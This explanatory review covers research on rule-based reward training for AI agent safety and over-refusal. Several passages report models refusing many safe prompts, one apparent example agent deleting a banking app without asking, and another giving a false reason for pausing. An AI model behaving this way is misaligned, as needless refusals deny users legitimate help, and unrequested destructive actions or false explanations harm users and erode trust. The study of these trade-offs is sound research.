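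### The version with three checks

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with a simplified version of this reward. The simplified version uses three yes-or-no checks: whether the agent called any tool, whether it called only tools on a safe list, and whether it refused.

| Task | The agent earns 1 point if it |
|---|---|
| Benign | calls any tool |
| Sensitive | calls at least one tool, and only safe ones |
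| Harmful | refuses and calls no tool |

Anything else earns 0, and so does an answer that reaches the length limit before it finishes. The harmful-task rule addresses cases where the agent makes a harmful call and then politely refuses, and the benign-task rule discourages the agent from avoiding tools. But an agent that checked the calendar when asked about the weather would still earn the full point.

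Loye and colleagues removed the confirmation step, so an agent that pauses to ask before a sensitive action now earns nothing. They call their changes minor, but this one matters a good deal because their comparison tests a cruder reward than the one Sha and colleagues designed.

### How RUBAS scores an agent

RUBAS gives up to four scores to everything the agent did during a task:

- **Tool-use safety:** whether it chose permitted tools and used them in an acceptable order.
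- **Argument safety:** whether the details that it passed to the tools were safe, such as the amount of a payment.
- **Response safety:** whether its final answer was safe.
- **Helpfulness:** whether it completed a legitimate task.

For each training task, GPT-5.1 fills in a template with specific criteria, such as "must call this tool". Ordinary programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused, which the safety model Qwen3Guard judges. These programs need tool calls with clear names and arguments. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, notes that most work on agent safety has studied systems with such tool calls.

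Each score runs from −1, if the agent meets none of the criteria, to 1, if it meets them all. The total is a weighted average:

| Score | Weight on harmful tasks | Weight on sensitive tasks | Weight on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Argument safety | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

If an agent refuses a benign task and gets 1 on all three safety scores and −1 for helpfulness, its total is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 3.0) / 4.5, or −0.33. The same scores on a sensitive task give (2.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5) / 8.5, or 0.41. Completing the sensitive task safely would score 1, so training would still favour completion if the model ever managed it. But a failed attempt with an unsafe argument would score −0.06, well below the 0.41 for refusing. Refusal loses this advantage if GPT-5.1 included a strict requirement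 to call a tool, so the penalty for over-refusal depends partly on how GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria.

### RUBAS against the three checks

Loye and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on the same tasks. Average risk combines four tests, which cover general unsafe behaviour, openly malicious requests, and malicious instructions hidden in tool results or added to the user's prompt. The "single verdict" reward depends only on whether Qwen3Guard classifies the final answer as safe.

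| Model | Reward | Average risk | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 52.7% | 83.7 |
| | Three checks | 24.2% | 80.8 |
| | Single verdict | 26.0% | 79.2 |
| | RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Untrained | 54.8% | 85.3 |
| | Three checks | 26.4% | 81.2 |
| | Single verdict | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| | RUBAS | 24.8% | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Untrained | 37.1% | 68.4 |
| | Three checks | 24.6% | 0.0 |
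| | Single verdict | 20.7% | 0.0 |
| | RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0 |

The three checks achieved 77% of RUBAS's reduction in risk on Qwen3-8B and 95% on Qwen3-14B. RUBAS's 8.3-point lead on Qwen3-8B is probably real, but its 1.6-point lead on Qwen3-14B could easily be chance, since the results come from single training runs.

Loye and colleagues also chose the weights in a way that slightly favours RUBAS. They used the safety and BFCL measures from the main results to compare fixed weights with weights that a language model picked for each task, and kept the fixed ones. That choice improved safety by 0.1 to 3.0 points, depending on the model. It can't explain RUBAS's lead on Qwen3-8B, but it might explain its lead on Qwen3-14B.

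Both rewards lowered the Qwen models' BFCL scores by about 3 or 4 points. With 2,501 test cases, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the declines are probably real. The 1.3-point difference between the two rewards on Qwen3-8B could be noise.

Loye and colleagues then removed one score at a time. Removing response safety lowered the safety result (100 minus average risk) by 12.0 points, and removing tool-use safety lowered it by 5.7. Removing argument safety raised the safety result by 6.2 points but lowered the BFCL score by 3.8. Removing helpfulness lowered the BFCL score by 2.1 points. They credit the helpfulness score with preventing over-refusal, although BFCL scores don't distinguish refusals from other failures.

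One of their sample answers shows how needless caution can be mistaken for safety. A user asks the agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a full phone. The model trained with three checks deletes two apps, including a banking app, without asking. The RUBAS model asks which apps to remove, and Loye and colleagues present this as recognising the risk. But its printed reasoning contains no mention of risk. The reason it gives for asking is that no tool can show how much space each app uses, which is false. It could safely have looked up the sizes before asking.

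### The collapse on GLM-4.7-Flash

After training with the three checks, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 0.0 on BFCL. In most test cases it either repeated the same text or failed to call a tool. Loye and colleagues repeated the training with two more random seeds, and the model collapsed both times.

The broken model still looks safer than the RUBAS one, with an average risk of 24.6% against 28.2%. The lowest risk in the experiments, 6.9%, came from another broken version of GLM, trained on preference pairs. Safety scores alone would have ranked the broken models first, because an agent that can't use tools can't do much harm with them.

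The cause of GLM's collapse isn't clear. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. With the three checks, any tool call on a harmful task scored zero, so 85% of the tasks taught the model not to call tools. But neither Qwen model collapsed when trained on the same tasks, and GLM also collapsed under the single-verdict reward, which had no rule about tool calls. Loye and colleagues suspect GLM's design, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. RUBAS's more detailed reward avoided the collapse, though it reduced risk less on GLM than on the other models.

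Something similar can happen without reinforcement learning. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot that trained models on 80 refusals of harmful requests and 80 ordinary answers. Afterward, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling their tool on benign requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began repeating tool-call text.

### Measuring refusals directly

BFCL would detect a model that refused everything, but it could easily miss one that refused only tasks that look risky. That kind of over-refusal is a concern because the 118 benign training tasks were all low-risk, so only the 235 sensitive ones could teach the agent to go ahead with a task that looks dangerous. In chat models, the choice of safe prompts strongly affected over-refusal.

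*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that look risky but that the user has authorised, and on matching tasks that look routine but are forbidden. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the authorised tasks, while an "uncensored" version of the same model completed 90.2%. That gap suggests that caution, rather than lack of skill, caused most of the ordinary version's failures. However, the uncensored version blocked only 66.4% of the forbidden actions, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary version.

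Two other teams do report how often agents refused benign tasks before and after safety training. They used different tests, so the table is useful only for comparing the same model before and after training.

| Study | Model | Benign tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 15% | 74% → 87% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 13% → 23% | 86% → 89% |
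| Agarwal and colleagues | Phi-4 | 43% → 19% | 94% → 88% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 10.4% → 8.2% | 15.6% → 81.2% |

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used a language model to compare pairs of attempts and pick the safer and more appropriate one. They deliberately avoided detailed written criteria, so their reward is not rule-based. Phi-4, which had refused far too much, improved greatly, but Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on benign tasks rose by 10 points while it improved by 3 points on harmful ones. The tasks come from AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with benign versions. Loye and colleagues also used AgentHarm but reported only its harm score. Running their trained models on the benign versions would have measured over-refusal directly.

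The method in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) is closer to a rule-based reward. The model proposes eight corrections to each of its own failed attempts, and mostly automatic checks score them for security, usefulness, over-refusal and valid tool use. Corrections that merely refuse a legitimate task don't pass. The model learns from the best corrections, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

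Needless refusals fell by 2 to 4 percentage points in all five main models tested, averaged over three runs. On Qwen3-8B, the share of benign tasks completed also rose, from 74.2% to 83.6%. Removing the over-refusal score lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 39.2% to 30.2%. The paper reports no refusal rate for that version, so it is unclear how much of the small fall in refusals came from scoring over-refusal directly.

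## Whether the gains hold on prompts unlike the training prompts

A penalty for refusing safe requests affects a model only through the safe requests it sees in training, so how it treats other safe requests depends on how it generalises. The choice of training prompts can make a large difference. In a 2026 experiment with a rule-based reward, a Llama 3 model trained with ordinary instructions as its safe prompts refused 98.5% of the hard safe prompts in OR-Bench, compared with 57.1% when the safe training prompts resembled the harmful ones. OpenAI's deployed models also score lower on XSTest than its 2024 experiment would suggest, but those scores don't isolate the effect of the rewards.

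### Why the penalty may not carry over

The penalty has an effect only if the training set contains safe prompts that the model sometimes refuses. Even a cautious model nearly always answers a request for a poem about autumn, so the penalty rarely applies to a prompt like that.

On harmful prompts, the reward favours refusal regardless of which feature of the request led to it. A model that refuses because of the harmful intent earns the same reward as one that refuses anything about locks or passwords. Only safe prompts on those topics would distinguish the two models.

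Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured this kind of spillover in Llama 2. For a safe prompt, they define the model's preference for refusing as:

m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

A training step on harmful prompts changes m by approximately:

learning rate × (overlap with refusing − overlap with answering)

Each overlap is a dot product of two gradients, which are lists of the adjustments training would make to the model's parameters. One gradient comes from the harmful prompts, and the other from training the model to either refuse or answer the safe prompt. If the overlap were 5 for refusing and 2 for answering, and the learning rate were 0.01, one step would add 0.03 to m. After fifty such steps, a refusal would be about 4.5 times as likely relative to the helpful answer.

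The researchers found that gradients from different harmful prompts point in similar directions, so their effects add up. On safe prompts that look risky, these gradients overlapped more with refusing than with answering. They overlapped little with plainly harmless prompts. The measurements come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers. Reinforcement learning also makes chosen answers more likely, so rewarding refusals should cause similar spillover, though the researchers didn't test that.

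### Generic and matched safe prompts

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the effect of the safe prompts directly. They used PPO and a rule-based reward to train an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, whose refusals another developer had mostly removed, to refuse harmful requests. One run took its safe prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, while the other used safe prompts derived from the harmful training prompts.

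GPT-4o made the matched prompts by removing the harmful intent from each harmful prompt and keeping everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. The researchers kept a matched prompt only if GPT-4o answered it.

The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. For harmful prompts, the refusal rate is 100 minus the attack success rate reported by Xue and colleagues, which is the percentage of answers without a refusal phrase.

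| Prompts | Before training | Generic safe prompts | Matched safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: ordinary requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Safe: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe: database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Safe: JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 67.0 | 18.0 |
| Safe: OR-Bench hard set | 16.8 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Harmful: JailbreakBench | 20.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Harmful: SORRY-Bench | 14.3 | 91.8 | 74.7 |
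| Harmful: HEx-PHI | 15.5 | 99.7 | 90.3 |

The model trained with generic prompts refused 98.5% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, almost as high a rate as the 99.7% for harmful prompts in HEx-PHI. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked risky. A developer who saw only the first three rows would miss this, because the model refused only about three more of 180 Koala requests than before and still answered every mathematics problem.

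Training on matched prompts instead of generic ones made the model much better at telling safe requests from harmful ones. The clearest evidence comes from JailbreakBench, whose safe requests mirror its harmful ones. On that benchmark, switching to matched prompts cut refusals of safe requests by 49 percentage points and refusals of harmful requests by only 5.

The switch also made the model less safe. Attack success on HEx-PHI was 9.7% with matched prompts (32 of 330 requests) and 0.3% with generic ones (1 of 330). On SORRY-Bench, it was 25.3% with matched prompts and 8.2% with generic ones. Some of the drop in over-refusal therefore comes from the model being less cautious, but a general loss of caution would not produce such different changes on the two halves of JailbreakBench.

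Even with matched prompts, the model refused more than three times as many of OR-Bench's hard prompts as it had before training. But that rate isn't unusual for a model of its kind. Cui and colleagues found that Meta's standard Llama 3 8B, which has its refusals intact, refused 69.3% of the same set.

### How close the match has to be

Xue and colleagues also repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model trained with Alpaca refused 57.2% of the ordinary Koala requests and 95.8% of the mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% and 0% under the rule-based reward. The reward evidently limited over-refusal on everyday prompts, but it made almost no difference on OR-Bench's hard set, where the fine-tuned model refused 99.9%.

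The researchers then used fine-tuning to test how closely the safe prompts have to match the harmful ones. They had GPT-4o rewrite the matched prompts, first allowing it to drop one detail and then several. In the filing cabinet example, the first rewrite removed the word "legally", and the second left a general question about obtaining documents from an office.

| Safe prompts used in fine-tuning | Koala requests refused | SORRY-Bench attack success |
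|---|---|---|
| Matched | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Matched, up to one detail dropped | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Matched, several details dropped | 60.3% | 4.2% |
| Alpaca | 57.2% | 1.4% |

Dropping a single detail removed most of the benefit. This is surprising given how similar the prompts still were, and the result comes from one run of each version. If it holds up, a developer would need safe prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, and a broad set of loosely related prompts would help little.

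### How far to trust the experiment

The reward is the least clear part of the study. Xue and colleagues describe it as a rule-based check of whether the response is harmful, citing Mu and colleagues for the method, but they don't explain how it scored a refusal of a safe prompt. They also don't mention a learned reward model. OpenAI's more detailed reward might have worked better with generic prompts.

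There were also far fewer matched safe prompts (248) than safe prompts from Alpaca (about 22,000). If training drew on both sets equally often, the model saw each matched prompt roughly 90 times as often as each Alpaca prompt. But there were presumably about as many rewritten prompts as originals, and the rewritten ones worked much less well, so similarity probably explains more of the result than repetition does.

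The scoring is crude because a program detected both refusals of safe prompts and failed attacks by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A harmless suggestion in reply to a harmful request would therefore count as a successful attack. Phrase matching can also miss refusals, though probably not enough to matter here. On samples from six models, Cui and colleagues found that phrase matching gave refusal rates 0.2 to 5.5 points lower than GPT-4 did, whereas the gap between generic and matched prompts on the hard set is 41 points.

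The paper's summary averages don't match its columns. Xue and colleagues define the average as the mean of the average refusal rate on the safe sets and the average attack success on the harmful sets.

| Model | Printed average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.7 | 45.0 |
| Generic safe prompts | 45.7 | 18.8 |
| Matched safe prompts | 30.2 | 14.8 |

A second table in the paper gives the same individual scores for the untrained model but an average of 89.95, which is the sum of the two figures instead of their mean. Matched prompts perform best either way, but their lead over generic prompts shrinks from 15.5 points to about 4. The individual scores are more useful than either average, because three of the five safe sets hardly test over-refusal.

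### What this implies for the other experiments

OpenAI's safe training prompts included borderline requests, so they were more like the matched prompts than like Alpaca. Training on them probably helped RBR-PPO avoid over-refusal on similar test requests, but it can't explain RBR-PPO's advantage over Human-PPO, which trained on the same prompts. A developer who copied OpenAI's reward but used ordinary instructions as the safe prompts might get a much more cautious model.

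Results from other methods are mixed. SAVeR²'s gains carried over from the source of its safe prompts to XSTest and OKTest, which is good evidence that gains can extend to new collections of safe prompts that look risky. AlphaAlign's gains on CoCoNot were small and appeared on only some of the three models.

Well-chosen training prompts don't always have a large effect either. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal representations to find safe prompts near the boundary between what it answered and what it refused. They trained Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on preference pairs built from either these prompts or randomly chosen safe prompts that looked risky.

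| Refusals on OR-Bench's hard set | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.5% | 52.3% |
| Random prompts | 75.1% | 50.8% |
| Prompts near the boundary | 73.8% | 49.5% |

The selected prompts reduced refusals by less than 3 points, about twice as much as the random ones. These models had already learned to over-refuse, whereas Xue and colleagues added safe prompts while the model was first learning to refuse. Matched prompts may be better at preventing over-refusal than at undoing it, although the training methods also differed.

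### OpenAI's deployed models on XSTest and WildChat

Deployed models face a far wider range of prompts than any experiment includes. OpenAI lists GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini among the models it trained with rule-based rewards. GPT-4o came out between the two, so it was very likely trained with them too. The rules and weights used for the deployed models aren't public.

OpenAI (2024) tested GPT-4o in the system card, or safety report, for its o1 reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) tested a later version of GPT-4o in the system card for o3-mini. The "standard" and "challenging" tests in the table are OpenAI's own.

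| Test | RBR-PPO, 2024 paper | GPT-4o, December 2024 | GPT-4o, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe questions answered | 99.5% | 92.4% | 88% |
| Standard test, safe prompts answered | – | 91% | 90% |
| WildChat, answers without unsafe content | 96.0% | 94.5% | – |
| Challenging test, answers without unsafe content | – | 71.3% | 80% |

GPT-4o's XSTest score is much worse than RBR-PPO's, but the two scores probably cover different questions. RBR-PPO was tested on only 198 of the 250 safe questions, while GPT-4o's score comes from the o1 system card, which evidently uses all 250. The card reports scores of 92.4%, 94%, 97.6% and 94.8% for its four models, and each corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 250. With 198 questions, 97.6% and 94.8% would be impossible unless OpenAI averaged several answers to each question.

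On that basis, GPT-4o refused 19 questions in December and 30 in January. All of those refusals could be among the 52 questions that Mu and colleagues left out, which would mean GPT-4o refused none of the other 198. That is an extreme case, but it isn't far-fetched, since nearly all of GPT-4's refusals in the original XSTest study were on privacy questions. The lower scores could therefore reflect topics missing from the 2024 experiment.

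Since Helpful-PPO also scored 99.5% without any safety training, any part of a deployed model's safety training could be responsible for a lower score.

The WildChat scores are closer together, but they aren't directly comparable either. For the system card, OpenAI used the 200 conversations that its moderation model scored highest in each category of harm. The 2024 paper used 790 prompts that the moderation model had flagged as unsafe. GPT-4o's prompts may have been harder, so its slightly lower score is not good evidence that it is less safe.

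The most severe over-refusal in the o1 system card is GPT-4o's on prompts that combine text and images. GPT-4o answered only 48% of the safe combinations, compared with 91% of the safe text prompts in the standard test. It avoided unsafe output on 99% of the unsafe combinations. The o1 model answered 96% of the safe combinations and avoided unsafe output on 96% of the unsafe ones, so a model can avoid most unsafe output without refusing as many safe requests as GPT-4o did. The cause of GPT-4o's over-refusal could be the reward, the image training data or something else.

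### The same models on OR-Bench

Cui and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, compared the models through public interfaces with no system prompt. GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Model | Hard safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first 2023 version | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 version | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, original | 6.7% | 15.1% |
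| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% |

The later GPT-3.5 Turbo refused far fewer safe prompts than the first version but accepted about seven times as many toxic ones. GPT-4 Turbo matched the later version's refusal rate on safe prompts and accepted less than a tenth as many toxic prompts. Rule-based rewards could have produced that improvement, but GPT-4 Turbo was also a much more capable model, and OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether the 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had such rewards too.

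Despite rule-based rewards, the August version of GPT-4o also refused almost twice as many safe prompts as the original, and it was hardly any safer. Llama 3.1 405B, from another developer, came fairly close to the original GPT-4o on both measures.

Cui and colleagues built the hard set in a way that favours OpenAI's newer models. They chose safe prompts that at least three large models had refused. The models they name for this step include GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, but no version of GPT-4. Choosing prompts that a model has refused raises its refusal rate, so GPT-4o looks better next to these models than it would on a neutral set. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of three models that voted on whether each prompt was safe, but voting doesn't guarantee a low refusal rate, since Gemini 1.5 Pro also voted and refused 88% of the hard set.

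The toxic prompts don't follow OpenAI's policy either. The original GPT-4o accepted 46.8% of the sexual prompts and none of the self-harm prompts. Some of the sexual requests may have been acceptable under OpenAI's rules, which would make GPT-4o's overall acceptance rate of 15.1% look worse than it should.

None of these scores can isolate the effect of the reward, because OpenAI has not published two versions of GPT-4o that differ only in whether they were trained with it. The deployed models differ from RBR-PPO in training data, policies and general ability, and OpenAI changes them between releases.

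OpenAI's later safe-completions method also rewards safe, indirect help, which a count of refusals would largely miss.

### Other languages

Refusal rates can vary greatly between languages. Pan and colleagues built MORBench, a set of 8,400 safe but toxic-looking prompts in seven languages. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 61% of the English prompts but only 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian. The larger Llama 2 models refused about a third of the English prompts and no more than 7% of the prompts in those four other languages.

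Pan and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in languages where their safety training is weaker. But Llama 2 was by far the most cautious in English. A simpler explanation is that safety training done mostly in English carries over only weakly to other languages. However, the researchers generated the prompts separately for each language, so the English ones may just have been harder.

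If the gains carried over only weakly to other languages, models would also comply with more unsafe requests in those languages than in English. *PowerBench* (2026) cites earlier research consistent with this, in which four models produced unsafe content more often in every other language tested than in English. The pattern for over-refusal is less consistent, because *PowerBench* also cites a study of African languages that found no clear difference from English in refusals of benign prompts.

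Training in many languages can reduce refusals of safe prompts in languages outside the training set. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports these refusals before and after template-based multilingual safety training, including in 16 languages held out of training. In Basque, one of the held-out languages, the refusal rate fell from 22.1% to zero for Apertus and from 22.0% to 4.9% for Llama. In English, it fell from 20.8% to 6.2% for Apertus but only from 6.4% to 5.8% for Llama.

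These results compare models before and after a whole course of training, so they can't show what a rule-based reward would do by itself. They do suggest that a developer could reduce over-refusal in a language even with no safety data in that language, provided the training covers enough other languages.

### Long conversations and other kinds of harm

An early refusal stays in the model's context at later turns, which could make further refusals more likely. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 30 safe scenarios with 20 prompts each, and people judged the answers. Over the 20 turns, the share of prompts answered fully fell from 70% to 56% for DeepSeek-R1 and from just under 40% to 27% for Qwen2-VL.

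Each model saw at most its last four responses, so the test has many turns but not a very long context. The test also doesn't compare training methods. Mu and colleagues give no results by conversation length, so it is unclear whether RBR-PPO would keep its low refusal rate late in a conversation.

OR-Bench also covers kinds of harm outside the four areas of OpenAI's example policy. Cui and colleagues tested four GPT-4 models, whose average refusal rate on hard safe prompts ranged from 2.2% to 15.6% in the four categories closest to the policy (sexual content, hate, illegal activity and self-harm). In the other six, it ranged from 7.0% for general harm to 16.0% for privacy. These ranges overlap so much that whether a category falls under the example policy seems to make little difference to how often these models refuse. But OpenAI's real policies cover more than the example, so the models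 had probably trained on some of the other areas too.

Developers could test this directly and fairly simply by training a model with rules and prompts for three of the four areas, then measuring over-refusal and unsafe compliance in the fourth. The results of Xue and colleagues suggest that the model might refuse too much there if its training included only generic safe prompts from that area. It might instead comply too readily if the harmful prompts in the other three areas had little in common with those in the fourth.
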